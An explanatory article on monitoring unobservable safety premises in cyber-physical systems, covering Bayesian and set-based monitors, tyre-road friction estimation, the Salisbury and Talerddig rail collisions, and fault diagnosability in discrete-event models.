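# Monitoring safety premises that cannot be observed: hidden state, latent parameters and other agents' intentions

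## Safety certificates and the premises a monitor cannot measure

A safety certificate is a proof or calculation that a machine under software control, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot, will stay out of danger. It is valid only if its premises hold. A premise, which researchers usually call an "assumption", is anything taken for granted in the certificate about the machine, its surroundings or the people and other machines nearby. Engineers cannot check every premise before the machine goes into service, since roads ice over and parts wear out. Many systems therefore have a monitor, a program that runs alongside the controller and uses the system's observations to assess whether a premise holds or danger is near. This is straightforward when a sensor measures the relevant quantity, but often no sensor does, and the monitor has to rely on indirect evidence.

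### What a certificate proves

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses a bouncing ball to explain how a proof relates to a machine. Cyber-physical systems are machines in which software and a physical process act on each other. In the model, the ball falls under gravity g from a height H, and whenever it reaches the ground its velocity v becomes −cv, where the damping coefficient c is a number from 0 to 1. Platzer proves that the ball always stays between the ground and height H. The proof assumes that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards and that c equals 1, so the ball loses no speed when it bounces. It relies on the equation 2gx = 2gH − v², where x is the ball's height, which remains true through every fall and bounce. Since v² is never negative, x can never exceed H.

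No real ball has c = 1, but the proof is still correct because it is about the model. Platzer remarks that renaming the proof file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" would not make any actual car safer.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the missing step into a formula. Let m be the model and x the material that engineers used at design time, such as training data and calibration logs. Let w be the real system and e the conditions it meets in operation. With ⊨ for "satisfies" and u for all four together, the scheme reads:

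(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here Ĝ is the guarantee about the model, A is the premise and G is the guarantee about the real system. Engineers can establish Ĝ by analysing the model. Whether A holds depends on the particular machine and can change from day to day, so further proofs about the model do not settle it.

When A fails, the formula does not establish whether the system is safe or unsafe. A ball with c = 0.8 that strikes the ground at 5 metres per second leaves it at 4. The monitor that Platzer derives from the proof requires the two speeds to match, so it raises an alarm at the first bounce. Yet this ball will never rise above H, and a proof that allowed any c up to 1 would have covered it. An alarm about a premise means that the certificate no longer applies, but the system may or may not be in danger.

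Li and colleagues also surveyed the assumptions researchers in the field make. They read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They labelled each assumption with one or more subjects, using 637 labels in all. Of these labels, 53.8% concerned the model itself, chiefly its mathematical form and its fit to the machine. Sensing and perception together accounted for 8.5%. Human behaviour was one of nine subjects that each made up less than 6%. Safety was the most common guarantee, but assumptions about perception appeared less often in support of safety than in support of performance, even though a design meant to be safe can fail when the system misses an obstacle.

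The low figure for human behaviour means little, because the survey left out research on interaction between humans and machines. The figure for sensing is more informative, though Li and colleagues note two reservations. The survey's broad label "system abstraction" may include some sensing assumptions, and a gap in published papers need not be a gap in deployed machines, since authors write under page limits. Li and colleagues also state that assumptions are "rarely specified" in a precise and testable form. The counts only partly support this general judgement of the field, because the survey did not record how often anyone had tested a premise on a real system. As a model of good practice, they point to a 2021 paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, whose safety guarantee depends on at most k sensor readings being lost in any window of m.

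### Hidden states, latent parameters and intentions

A monitor can check Yang and Ozay's premise by counting, but many premises cannot be checked this way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes more generally that some properties engineers have verified cannot be monitored directly while the system runs.

Some of these premises concern a hidden state, a changing quantity of the system or its surroundings that the sensors do not report. For example, a camper whose gas canister has no gauge lifts it and guesses from its weight how much gas is left. Other premises concern a latent parameter, which governs how a system responds and can be learned only from that response. Examples are the strength of a hired bicycle's brakes, the friction between a tyre and the road, and the ball's damping coefficient c. A ball that rebounds to 64% of the height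 it fell from has c = 0.8, but nobody can work that out before it bounces. A cyclist who never brakes likewise learns nothing about the brakes, so evidence about a latent parameter may arrive only when the system already depends on it.

Another agent's intention is harder to determine. When a car approaches a junction with its indicator flashing, the driver may mean to turn or may have forgotten to switch the indicator off. LaValle (2020), in *Planning Under Uncertainty*, separates uncertainty about the current state from uncertainty about what will happen next, and treats the two as largely independent. An intention involves both, because it is a present fact about the driver that matters for what the driver will do in a few seconds. By then, the driver may have changed plans in response to the machine that is trying to predict the move.

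### Situations with identical observations

All these premises involve partial observability, which means that different true states can produce the same observations. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define it with a function that deletes everything the observer cannot see at each moment of a system's history. Suppose that a pump reports only whether it is running. In one history, it runs for three steps without trouble. In another, an internal error occurs at the second step, but the pump keeps running. After the deletion, both histories are "running, running, running", so they are indistinguishable.

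The monitor's only input is the observed sequence, so if a healthy pump and a faulty one produce the same sequence, it must return the same verdict for both. Faster computers and better algorithms can't change this, and a monitor that decided at random would give each verdict with the same probability for both pumps. Another sensor can help, as can a test that makes the observed sequences differ, such as raising the load and watching the pressure. The theory of diagnosable faults is used to determine which faults must eventually have an observable effect.

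Real sensors are noisy, so two situations more often produce overlapping readings than identical ones. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that covers both cases. If an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in the other, the monitor's chance of permitting it can differ between them by at most δ, the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of readings. A monitor that permits the action at most 1% of the time where it is unsafe can therefore permit it at most 1% + δ of the time where it is safe. If the situations are indistinguishable, δ is 0, and the monitor blocks the action at least 99% of the time where it is safe, however long it observes. With δ = 0.3, it still blocks the safe action at least 69% of the time. Engineers call such refusals of safe actions conservatism.

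### Two ways to infer what no sensor reports

In one method, the monitor keeps a list of every state the observations have not ruled out. With each new reading, it replaces the listed states with all the states that could follow them, then removes those that could not have produced the reading.

LaValle's *Nondeterministic Information Spaces* works through a case with three states, 0, 1 and 2, arranged in a ring. An action moves the system forward by a chosen number of places, and chance may add one more. The sensor shows the number of the state plus an error of 0, 1 or 2. The system starts in state 0 or state 2, and a first reading of 2 rules out neither. An action of one place leads from 0 to 1 or 2, and from 2 to 0 or 1, so all three states are now possible. The sensor then shows 3, which state 0 cannot produce, so only states 1 and 2 remain possible. If a certificate's premise were "the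 system is not in state 0", the monitor would now have established it. The monitor would not yet have established the premise "the system is in state 2", which is true in LaValle's example, because that would require a reading of 4.

The same method handles latent parameters. An example in *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) contains a hidden bias with two possible values, and the set of consistent states has a branch for each. As long as the model's bounds are right, the true state always stays in the set. However, the set gives unlikely possibilities the same weight as likely ones. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma in existing tools, in which monitors that ignore sensor uncertainty may return verdicts with false confidence, while a tool that represents the uncertainty by intervals returns overly pessimistic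 ones.

The other method assigns a probability to each possible hidden state, given what the monitor has observed. This set of probabilities is usually called a belief, although *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games* uses the word for the list of possible states alone. After a new observation, the monitor updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of that observation in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

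Take a machine that has a hidden fault with a prior probability, before any reading, of 1%. A warning reading appears in 90% of faulty machines and in 5% of healthy ones. After a warning, the probability of a fault is

P(fault | warning) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%.

The figure is low because most machines are healthy. Among 10,000 machines, 100 have the fault and 90 of those show the warning, but so do 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. A second warning raises the probability to 77% if the two readings err independently, but adds nothing if a dirty sensor produced both. The probability also depends on the prior, and if 10% of machines had the fault instead of 1%, a single warning would raise it to 67%. A monitor that uses Bayes' rule therefore depends on further premises about how common faults are and how sensors err, and these too may be wrong for a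 given machine.

Hidden states change between readings, so the monitor also needs the probability of each change. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) state that the probability of a path, or sequence of hidden states, given the readings is the path's prior probability times the probability that it produces those readings, divided by the overall probability of the readings. Indistinguishable paths produce every sequence of readings with the same probability, so the ratio between their probabilities stays at its prior value. The monitor can still use these probabilities to act sensibly, but they provide no evidence about which path is real.

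### Established, violated or unknown

Bollig's monitors return one of three verdicts, which also apply directly to premises. A premise is established if it holds in every history that fits the observations, violated if it fails in every such history, and unknown otherwise. A monitor that works with a belief needs cut-offs to reach the same verdicts. For example, it could return "established" when the probability of a violation is below one in a million. The 15% in the worked example would count as unknown under any sensible cut-offs.

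A long run without a violation often leaves the verdict at unknown. Many premises have the form "this always holds", for example that the road's grip never falls below a certain value. One icy bend is enough to refute such a premise, but no finite number of dry bends can confirm it, because the next may be icy. Bollig gives a case in which confirmation is possible, where the system's model guarantees that no error can occur after a certain visible event. The monitor can return a positive verdict as soon as it observes that event, but this verdict is only as reliable as the model.

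A monitor may also raise no alarm because its sensors could not have detected the violation. In the worked example, a reading without a warning lowers the probability of a fault from 1% to about 0.1%, because most faulty machines produce warnings. If the warning circuit were disconnected, the same reading would leave the probability at 1%.

A monitor that scores danger needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from past labelled cases so that the expected error rate stays below a chosen level. For example, to miss at most 5% of dangerous cases, engineers with 99 past examples set the threshold so that at least 95 of them would have triggered the alarm. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) uses methods of this family to control missed alarms in a camera-based detector. The bound holds if past and future cases are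 exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Hardware wear, sensor drift or changed surroundings can break that condition, as *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns for two-armed robots.

### Alarms that leave time to act

A monitor may check whether a premise holds now or predict whether a violation is coming. Skurka and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation within a fixed number of future steps. Since the true path is hidden, their monitor averages the risk over all possible paths, weighting each by its probability given the readings. Suppose a faulty machine has a 40% chance of failing dangerously in the next minute and a healthy one has a 0.1% chance. If the monitor assigns a 15% probability to the fault, the risk for the next minute is about 6%, which may well justify a shutdown even though the machine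 is probably healthy.

*Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) points out that predictive monitoring usually relies on a well-observed state. With blind spots and intermittent data, uncertainty grows quickly and the forecasts become overly conservative. The paper proposes planning which observations to make in order to reduce uncertainty about safety in particular.

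When a monitor raises an alarm, the system switches to a fallback, a safe action such as braking to a halt or breaking off a landing. The alarm has to come early because the fallback takes time. In Platzer's design, the monitor sits between the controller and the actuators and can override a command with the fallback. Wan and colleagues count an action as admissible only if the fallback remains feasible afterwards. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) includes lead time in its error rate by counting an unsafe flight as a miss if the system has not flagged it a set time in advance.

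Waiting for better evidence can therefore do more harm than acting on a doubtful verdict. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, and a delay of half a second adds another 10. An alarm 60 metres before an obstacle prevents the collision even if the obstacle's identity is still uncertain, while an alarm at 45 metres is too late at any level of certainty. On a slippery road that allows only half the deceleration, the car needs 90 metres, including the delay, so the alarm at 60 is also too late. The latest useful moment for the alarm depends on the friction between tyre and road, which is itself a latent parameter.

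## Friction under tyres and train wheels

A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow on a level road stops within a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The friction coefficient μ is the largest horizontal force the tyres can exert on the road, divided by the load that presses them onto it. From 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the car needs about 40 metres if μ is 0.8, a typical value for dry asphalt, and 106 metres if μ is 0.3, as on packed snow. A certificate that the car can always stop before an obstacle therefore needs a premise about μ. If the obstacle is another moving car, it also needs a premise about how hard that car can brake.

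### What gentle braking reveals

Until the tyres reach their friction limit, their force follows the driver's demand. If the driver brakes at 2 m/s², the acceleration sensor gives the same reading on dry asphalt and on snow. The braking force is 2/9.81 of the car's weight, so the reading shows only that μ is at least about 0.2. That lower bound guarantees a stop from 25 metres per second within 156 metres, almost four times the distance the car needs on a dry road.

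The friction force on each tyre cannot exceed μF_z, where μ is the friction coefficient and F_z is the load on the tyre. If braking or steering requires more force than this, the wheels begin to slide and the force stops growing. If a car slides while it slows at 3 m/s², μ is about 0.3, but by then the car cannot brake any harder and has lost some or all of its steering. Engineers use the word excitation for inputs strong enough to reveal an unknown parameter in a system's response. The excitation needed to estimate μ brings the car close to the point at which the driver loses control.

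The slip-slope method is an attempt to avoid this. A braked wheel always turns a little more slowly than the car's speed would require, even when it grips well. The difference, called slip, is

κ = (Rω − v) / v

where R is the wheel's radius and ω its rate of rotation. At low demand, the force grows almost in proportion to the slip, and the ratio between them varies with the road surface. If a certain ratio always went with a certain μ, a car could work out its limit while driving gently.

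Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, gives two reasons why most researchers have not relied on this method. First, the estimated slope is noisy. Suppose that gentle braking causes 1.0% slip on one surface and 1.2% on another. At 20 metres per second, this difference changes the speed of the wheel's rim by 0.04 metres per second, while the satellite speed readings in Ojala's simulation have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. Averaging many readings reduces this noise, but the car may reach a different surface while collecting them. Second, the slope does not always follow μ from one surface to another, and averaging does not correct this. The method replaces a premise about μ with a premise about how the slope relates to μ, and gentle driving cannot test either one.

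### Estimating μ with a Kalman filter

Most estimators compare the car's motion with a mathematical model of its tyres, often using an extended Kalman filter. The filter keeps a best estimate of each unknown quantity and a variance that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. Many times a second, it uses equations of motion to predict the quantities' next values, and the variances grow. It then corrects the estimates to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual sensor readings. The filter is called "extended" because it replaces curved relations with straight-line approximations at each update. The result approximates a belief updated by Bayes' rule, with a bell curve for each unknown.

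For μ alone, the correction is

μ_new = μ + K(y − h), with K = PH / (H²P + R)

Here y is the measured tyre force divided by the load, and h is the filter's prediction of y. P is the variance of the current estimate, and R now stands for the variance of the measurement. H is how much the prediction changes when μ changes by one unit.

Suppose the estimate of μ is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so P is 0.04. The wheels then slide, and the measured ratio is 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so R is 0.01. At the limit the ratio equals μ, so the predicted value is 0.8 and H is 1. K is therefore 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, and the estimate falls to 0.8 + 0.8 × (0.35 − 0.8) = 0.44. A second reading of 0.35, with the same standard deviation, lowers it to 0.40.

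In gentle driving, the predicted force hardly depends on the friction coefficient μ. If H, the sensitivity of the predicted force to μ, is exactly 0, the filter gain K is also 0, and the readings leave the estimate of μ unchanged while its variance P keeps growing. In practice, H is often small but not zero. Once P is large, K approaches 1/H, which is also large, so a slight error in the tyre model or the measured slip can cause a large change in the estimate, which engineers call drift.

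Ojala tested several filters for estimating the friction coefficient μ in a simulation. A saloon car drove over a flat surface with patches of different friction, and Ojala added random errors to the sensor signals. Some filters estimated μ jointly with the car's motion. Others were cascaded, with a first filter estimating the motion and tyre forces and a second deriving μ from them. Ojala ran each design with two tyre models. Adaptive versions ignored a tyre whenever its slip was less than three times the uncertainty of the slip estimate, because such moments provide no usable information about μ.

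Ojala's own method, FrictionMap, works on a recording after the drive. It first runs a filter forwards through the data and then a smoother backwards, so that later readings improve earlier estimates. It keeps only the moments when slip exceeded 0.15 and calculates μ at each as the total horizontal tyre force divided by the load. It then takes the five highest values from every 20-metre stretch, because the peak force defines the limit. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting curves, estimates μ between these points and supplies error bars.

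| Method | Mean error in μ | True μ within one standard deviation (target 68%) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint filter | 0.26–0.28 | 29–38% |
| Cascaded filter | 0.29 | 8–9% |
| Joint filter, adaptive | 0.14 | 88–90% |
| Cascaded filter, adaptive | 0.10–0.11 | 89–90% |
| FrictionMap (offline) | 0.05 | 75% |

The ordinary filters were inaccurate and overconfident. The true value should have been within one standard deviation of the estimate 68% of the time, but for the cascaded filters it was there less than a tenth of the time. A monitor that used these error bars would often return "established" for a false premise. The adaptive filters' error bars were too wide, which would make a monitor conservative but is the safer fault.

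An error of 0.10 in μ matters more on a slippery road. If μ is 0.8 and the filter's estimate is 0.9, the predicted stopping distance from 25 metres per second is 35 metres and the actual distance is 40. If μ is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.4, the predicted distance is 80 metres and the actual distance is 106. Only overestimates are dangerous, and the mean error does not distinguish them from underestimates. FrictionMap's errors were also uneven in size. Their root mean square, which gives large errors more weight, was 0.087, whereas errors that followed a bell curve with the same mean size would have given about 0.063. Ojala notes that the estimates did not follow the changes between patches perfectly, and attributes this to a lack of data points there. A driver passing from dry road to ice needs an accurate estimate at that change.

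Ojala made the simulated drive aggressive, with sharp acceleration, hard braking and pronounced steering, because every method in the test needs high slip to identify μ. Ojala expects worse results from ordinary driving, which reaches the limit of grip less often. The simulation also left out sloping roads and uneven surfaces, and Ojala set the initial slope of the filters' tyre models to that of the simulated tyre, an advantage that a production car with worn tyres would not have. The figures therefore show how well the methods can perform under aggressive driving, but do not establish how well they would estimate grip in a family car on an everyday journey.

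### Four substitutes for reaching the limit

A designer who cannot measure μ can put the lowest plausible value into the certificate. A car that must be able to stop within 40 metres may travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h) if μ is 0.8, but only at 8.9 m/s (32 km/h) if the designer assumes 0.1. On most days the car would be needlessly slow. A set-based monitor could raise the lower bound on μ after each firm braking, but it would have to lower it again wherever the surface might have changed. Researchers have proved guarantees for this type of monitor in an aircraft manoeuvre.

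The car could also brake to test the grip. To establish that μ is at least 0.5, it has to slow at 4.9 m/s² for a moment, which is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous with another car close behind. In a bend, braking and steering share the same grip, because the combined force on a tyre cannot exceed μF_z, so a test that reaches the limit leaves no spare grip for the turn. The test also measures grip only on road the car has already passed.

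Cameras can show the road ahead and weather services can report rain or frost, but neither measures a force. Black ice can look like wet asphalt, and a forecast covers a whole district. To estimate μ from an image or a temperature, engineers need a relation learned on other roads and other days, so the certificate also depends on that relation.

The last option is for vehicles to share their measurements, which is how Ojala intends FrictionMap to be used. A car that slid on a bridge could warn those behind it. But its measurement is minutes or hours old by the time another car arrives, and it depends on the first car's tyres. A shared map has firm values only where some car has reached the limit of grip. Where everyone has driven gently, it gives only lower bounds, which look the same for a good road and a moderately slippery one.

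Britain's railways have long used organised forms of the last three remedies. Drivers test their brakes while the train is moving, forecasters issue daily predictions of grip, and drivers report slippery track to one another. Staff had all of this evidence on the day of the collision at Salisbury.

### Leaves and drizzle at Salisbury

Steel wheels on steel rails have much less grip than tyres, and railway engineers call this grip adhesion. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2007) put μ at 0.20 or more on dry rail and 0.10 in wet weather, with values below 0.03 in severe conditions. A train's gentlest braking, at 0.3 m/s², needs a μ of at least 0.03, and emergency braking at 1.2 m/s² needs 0.12. Fallen leaves are the most common cause of very low values. Passing wheels crush them into a thin layer that bonds to the rail and is most slippery when slightly damp.

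On the evening of 31 October 2021, a train from London passed a red signal at Salisbury Tunnel Junction in Wiltshire and hit the side of another train. RAIB's *Collision between passenger trains at Salisbury Tunnel Junction, Wiltshire* (2023) lists many earlier signs of poor adhesion. Leaf fall was about two weeks late, so about 65% of the leaves were still on the trees when a storm that morning brought gusts of about 73 miles per hour. The day's adhesion forecast for the area was 7 on a scale from 0 (good) to 10 (very poor). A driver whose train struck a fallen tree near the junction told the signaller that the train had been slipping under braking, but in their conversation neither identified contaminated rails as a factor. In the afternoon, a colleague phoned the driver of the London train in his cab to warn him of poor adhesion on the approach to Salisbury.

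Network Rail, which owns the track, cleans the rails in autumn with trains that carry high-pressure water jets. It aimed to treat every line once every 24 hours. According to RAIB's interim report, *Collision between passenger trains at Salisbury Tunnel Junction* (2022), a cleaning train was due at the junction at 17:03, but engineering work on another line had moved it to about 23:00. The previous cleaning train had passed about 32 hours before the accident.

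Other evidence was reassuring and accurate, but it came from other stretches of rail. The driver had travelled towards London on the adjacent track that afternoon and had noticed no low adhesion. On the way back, the train slowed normally in the routine brake test soon after leaving London. The weather was dry along the route, and the wheels did not slide at any of the station stops. Between 18:35 and 18:40, a band of drizzle crossed the line near Salisbury and moved on before the train arrived in the dark. After the accident, investigators found medium to heavy contamination on the train's track in places where the adjacent track had very little, although the trees on both sides were much the same.

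The driver normally began braking for the junction at a bridge. This time he expected slippery rails near the fallen tree, about 250 metres further on, and decided to brake from there instead, but he did not see the tree in the dark. At 18:42:02, travelling at 86 miles per hour (138 km/h), he applied the brakes about 1,560 metres before the red signal. According to the stopping formula, with an allowance for the downhill slope, stopping at the signal required a μ of about 0.035 from the bridge and about 0.05 from the point where he braked, roughly a kilometre later.

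The wheels began to slide at once. Six seconds later the driver selected full braking, and after another six seconds the emergency brake, which on this type of train provides no additional force. Wheel slide protection, the railway counterpart of a car's anti-lock brakes, released and reapplied the brakes on sliding wheels to make the best use of the available grip, but could not increase it. The train also blew sand onto the rails to raise μ, but this type of train applies the sand at the third pair of wheels, so the first two pairs run on untreated rail. An automatic safeguard detected that the train was approaching the red signal too fast and triggered emergency braking, which had no effect because the brakes were already fully on.

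The train passed the signal and struck the other train about 200 metres beyond it, at about 52 miles per hour. Thirteen passengers and one member of staff needed hospital treatment. Over the 55 seconds of braking, the recorded speed fell at an average of about 0.28 m/s², and at that rate the train would have needed about 2.7 kilometres to stop. Both figures are uncertain because the recorder derived the speed from the rotation of a pair of wheels, and sliding wheels turn too slowly. In its interim report, RAIB gave friction values between 0.02 and 0.2 for the wet rails after the accident and judged from the deceleration that friction had been near 0.02 while the train was braking.

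RAIB found three causes: very low adhesion, braking that began too late for the conditions, and brakes that could not compensate. It made ten recommendations. Those to Network Rail included better control of lineside vegetation, better rail cleaning, a better response to signs of low adhesion, and an assessment of the risk at signals that trains approach over slippery track. RAIB also recommended that the train operator teach its drivers to recognise and report such track, and that the industry examine braking technologies other than sand and wheel slide protection. It also called for research into how leaf layers build up and how long treatments last. ORR (2025), Britain's rail regulator, closed the research recommendation in August 2025 on the grounds that Network Rail had considered it and taken action.

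### Automatic train protection at Talerddig

The driver at Salisbury chose when to brake, but on the Cambrian lines in Wales a computer supervises that choice. The European Train Control System (ETCS) continuously calculates the highest speed from which a train can still stop where its permission to proceed ends, and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds it. The calculation acts as a certificate, the speed check as a monitor and automatic braking as the fallback. On 21 October 2024, a train under this supervision failed to stop in a passing loop near Talerddig and collided head-on with another. One passenger died. RAIB's *Report 08/2026* (2026) quotes the chief inspector, who described it as the first fatal collision between trains in more than 25 years.

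The certificate rested on an assumed braking rate. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026) traces this premise to the project documents, which assumed a "normal" level of adhesion that the standards of the time did not define. Network Rail's engineers had considered allowing for every adhesion level, but a 2010 document stated that this would make the system "overly conservative in normal operation", and left drivers to adapt to very low adhesion.

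Other safety decisions relied on the same premise. A seven-page risk assessment from 2008, written for the whole line, put the maximum rate at which a train might exceed its permitted speed or distance at 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or once in 500 million hours of running. The loop had a safety margin of 81 metres beyond the stopping point instead of the usual 180, because ETCS was supposed to prevent overruns. The simple form of assessment also meant that nobody examined the track beyond that margin, a single track on a steep descent that Network Rail had listed as at high risk of low adhesion.

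The train's approach is an example of insufficient excitation. The driver first braked twice at the lowest setting, which slows this type of train by about 3% of g and so needs a μ of only 0.03. The wheels did not slide. Full braking needs about 0.09, and RAIB later estimated that μ on the approach was 0.06, so the light braking gave no sign that full braking would fail. After a few seconds at the middle setting, ETCS applied the full brakes as a fallback at 91 km/h, about 640 metres before the stopping point. The wheels began to slide about a second later, which was the first sign of low adhesion.

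From there, the train had to slow by an average of 0.5 m/s² to stop in time, but it slowed by only about 0.32 m/s². It passed the stopping point at 54 km/h and left the loop at 33 km/h. It did not slow down on the descent, where RAIB's estimate of μ falls to 0.035. On a slope of 1 in 56, about 0.018 of that is needed to keep the train from speeding up. The rest would have slowed the train at peak grip, which the estimate describes, but sliding wheels have less grip. The train was travelling at 39 km/h when it hit the other train, 1,080 metres past its stopping point.

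RAIB could not measure these values of μ directly either. About eight hours later, after more rain, its investigators measured values between 0.03 and 0.09. They estimated the earlier values by connecting the train's own wheel slide equipment to a simulator and trying different adhesion profiles until the simulated speed matched the recorded one. RAIB considers the result an adequate average, although the real values would have varied along the track.

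The indirect evidence of low adhesion beforehand was weaker than at Salisbury. A cleaning train had treated the line the night before, and a visual inspection of part of the loop the previous afternoon had raised no concerns, though RAIB notes that a leaf film can be too thin to see and still cause low adhesion. The forecast for the evening was 6, again in the "poor" band, but that warning applies to many autumn days, so it gives a driver little reason to drive differently on any one of them. A light shower dampened the rails about 15 minutes before the train arrived.

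No driver had reported abnormally low adhesion there that day. This was weak evidence of good grip, because under the rules drivers only had to report adhesion that was worse than they would expect for the place and conditions. The driver of the oncoming train was struggling for grip on the same slope that evening, but did not think the conditions were exceptional enough to report. A shared map compiled from such reports would leave out places where drivers already expect poor grip.

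Sand would have prevented the accident. In RAIB's simulations, a working automatic sander that delivered 2 kilograms a minute stopped the train before its stopping point, and one that delivered 1.5 kilograms a minute stopped it there or very slightly beyond. The real sander delivered none, probably because of an electrical fault. Staff had seen sand come out when they tested it the day before, but the test button bypassed the part of the circuit in which investigators later found the faults. The cab had no indicator to show whether sand was flowing. A separate emergency sander was available, but the driver expected the adhesion to improve, as it had on earlier occasions, and did not think of using it.

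RAIB concluded that the signalling and the trains relied on safety models that did not match. Under the signalling model, trains would brake at a predictable rate whatever the adhesion. Trains of this type could not reliably achieve that rate without sand when μ was between 0.05 and 0.09, a range that the industry's own manual associates with typical autumn mornings. The certificate therefore had a further premise, that the sander worked, and RAIB found no evidence that any of the organisations directly involved had recognised how much depended on it. RAIB judged the mismatch a possible underlying factor, and was more confident in its conclusions about the adhesion and the sanders.

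There had been opportunities to correct this. In 2007, RAIB recommended that Network Rail review the assumptions about low adhesion in the new signalling system, and the regulator reported in 2014 that this had been done. The system's specification also included a function for sending trains a changed adhesion value to use in calculating braking, but in 2011 the Department for Transport agreed that the Cambrian project, a pilot scheme, could do without it. The function would have let ETCS require earlier braking on slippery days, although someone would still have had to supply the value.

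The operator has since rewired the test button to check the whole circuit. An industry standard revised in March 2025 no longer supports a simple risk assessment based only on the presence of automatic protection. RAIB also asked Network Rail to review the assumptions behind the Cambrian assessment and to improve protection against overruns in future versions of such systems. RAIB expects that, even with working sanders, drivers will have to adapt their driving before the wheels slide when μ falls below 0.05.

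## A fault that sends no signal

The test of the sander at Talerddig bypassed the faulty part of the circuit, so a monitor that received only the test results could not have detected the failure. Engineers can find such blind spots in advance with a model that lists every event that can happen in the machine and marks the ones that sensors report.

The theory behind this grew out of work in the early 1990s on car exhaust systems at Ford and on heating and ventilation at Johnson Controls, as Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis recount in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (2018). Both firms had few sensors, and in heating systems the faulty parts were hard to reach. Models made of separate events suit abrupt faults, such as a stuck valve or a pump that will not switch off, but slow changes such as sensor drift call for other methods.

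### A deadline for detection

In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues defined when a hidden fault is diagnosable. After every occurrence, whatever the machine does next, it must within a bounded number of events produce observations that no healthy run could produce. For a single fault f, the condition is

∃n ∀s ∀t: (f ∈ s and |t| ≥ n) ⇒ every w ∈ L with P(w) = P(st) contains f

L is the set of all event sequences that the model permits. The sequence s contains the fault, t is its continuation, and |t| is the number of events in t. P deletes the events that no sensor reports, so P(w) = P(st) means that w and st produce the same sensor reports. The deadline n comes first in the formula, so a single value of n has to cover every faulty run.

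Take a pump that reports a when it starts and b when it stops. While it is idle, its bearing may crack, an event f that no sensor reports. With numbers for the pump's internal states, the model is:

- healthy pump: 0 –a→ 1 –b→ 0
- fault: 0 –f→ 2
- cracked pump: 2 –a→ 3 –b→ 2

A healthy pump and a cracked one both emit the events a, b, a, b forever. No matter how many events a monitor observes after the fault, a healthy pump could have produced the same sequence. The fault is therefore not diagnosable, and the verdict on the premise "the bearing is sound" stays at unknown.

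Now suppose the pump has a thermal cut-out. A cracked bearing overheats during its first run, and the cut-out then blocks every further attempt to start and reports c. The cracked pump follows 2 –a→ 3 –b→ 4 –c→ 4, and no healthy run contains c. The first two events after the fault are another a and b, so the monitor cannot yet detect the fault. The third event is c, so the condition holds with n = 3.

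This deadline counts events, and three events may take a second or a month. If a fallback needs a certain amount of time to work, the certificate must also include a premise about how quickly events follow one another. Bollig gives an example with no deadline, in which the model guarantees that an event will eventually reveal every fault but allows any number of ordinary steps before it. A designer therefore cannot say how long the machine may run with a fault.

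A missing message is evidence of a fault only if the monitor can determine when one was due. In another of Bollig's examples, a machine shows the reading p at every step except the one where the error occurs, when it shows nothing. A monitor that counts steps detects the gap at once. If P deleted the silent step, as it does in the formula above, the fault would leave no trace.

### Searching for a matching pair

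A fault is not diagnosable if one faulty run and one healthy run produce the same observations forever. Sampath and colleagues searched for such pairs with a "diagnoser", an automaton that tracks every machine state consistent with the observations so far. According to Lafortune and colleagues, two groups independently found a faster test in the early 2000s that runs two copies of the model side by side.

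*Distributed Diagnosability Analysis with Petri Nets* (2015) joins the copies by fusing each observable event in one with the event of the same name in the other, so both copies must take it together. An event that no sensor reports moves only one copy. In the version from *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025), one copy cannot take the fault event, so it always represents a healthy machine.

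For the pump without a cut-out, the pair starts in states (0, 0). The fault moves only the second copy, taking the pair to (0, 2). Event a then leads to (1, 3), and b leads back to (0, 2). The healthy and cracked copies can repeat this loop forever with identical reports, so the fault is not diagnosable. With the cut-out, the pair goes from (0, 2) through (1, 3) to (0, 4) and can go no further, because the cracked copy can only report c and the healthy copy can only report a. The longest matching path after the fault has two events, so the third event always reveals the fault.

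*Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) notes that the test runs in polynomial time because the joined model is only quadratic in the size of the original. A model with 20 states has at most 400 pairs of states, but more than a million possible sets of states for a diagnoser to track.

*A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) shows that the standard versions of the test usually fail unless two premises hold, that the machine never halts and that it never runs forever without an observable event. Suppose the cracked pump seized in state 4 and sent nothing more. The search would still get stuck at (0, 4), which would wrongly suggest that the fault is diagnosable, because the monitor would receive a and b followed by silence, just as it would from a healthy pump at rest. *Revisiting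 delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019) gives a variant of the test that needs neither premise and still runs in polynomial time.

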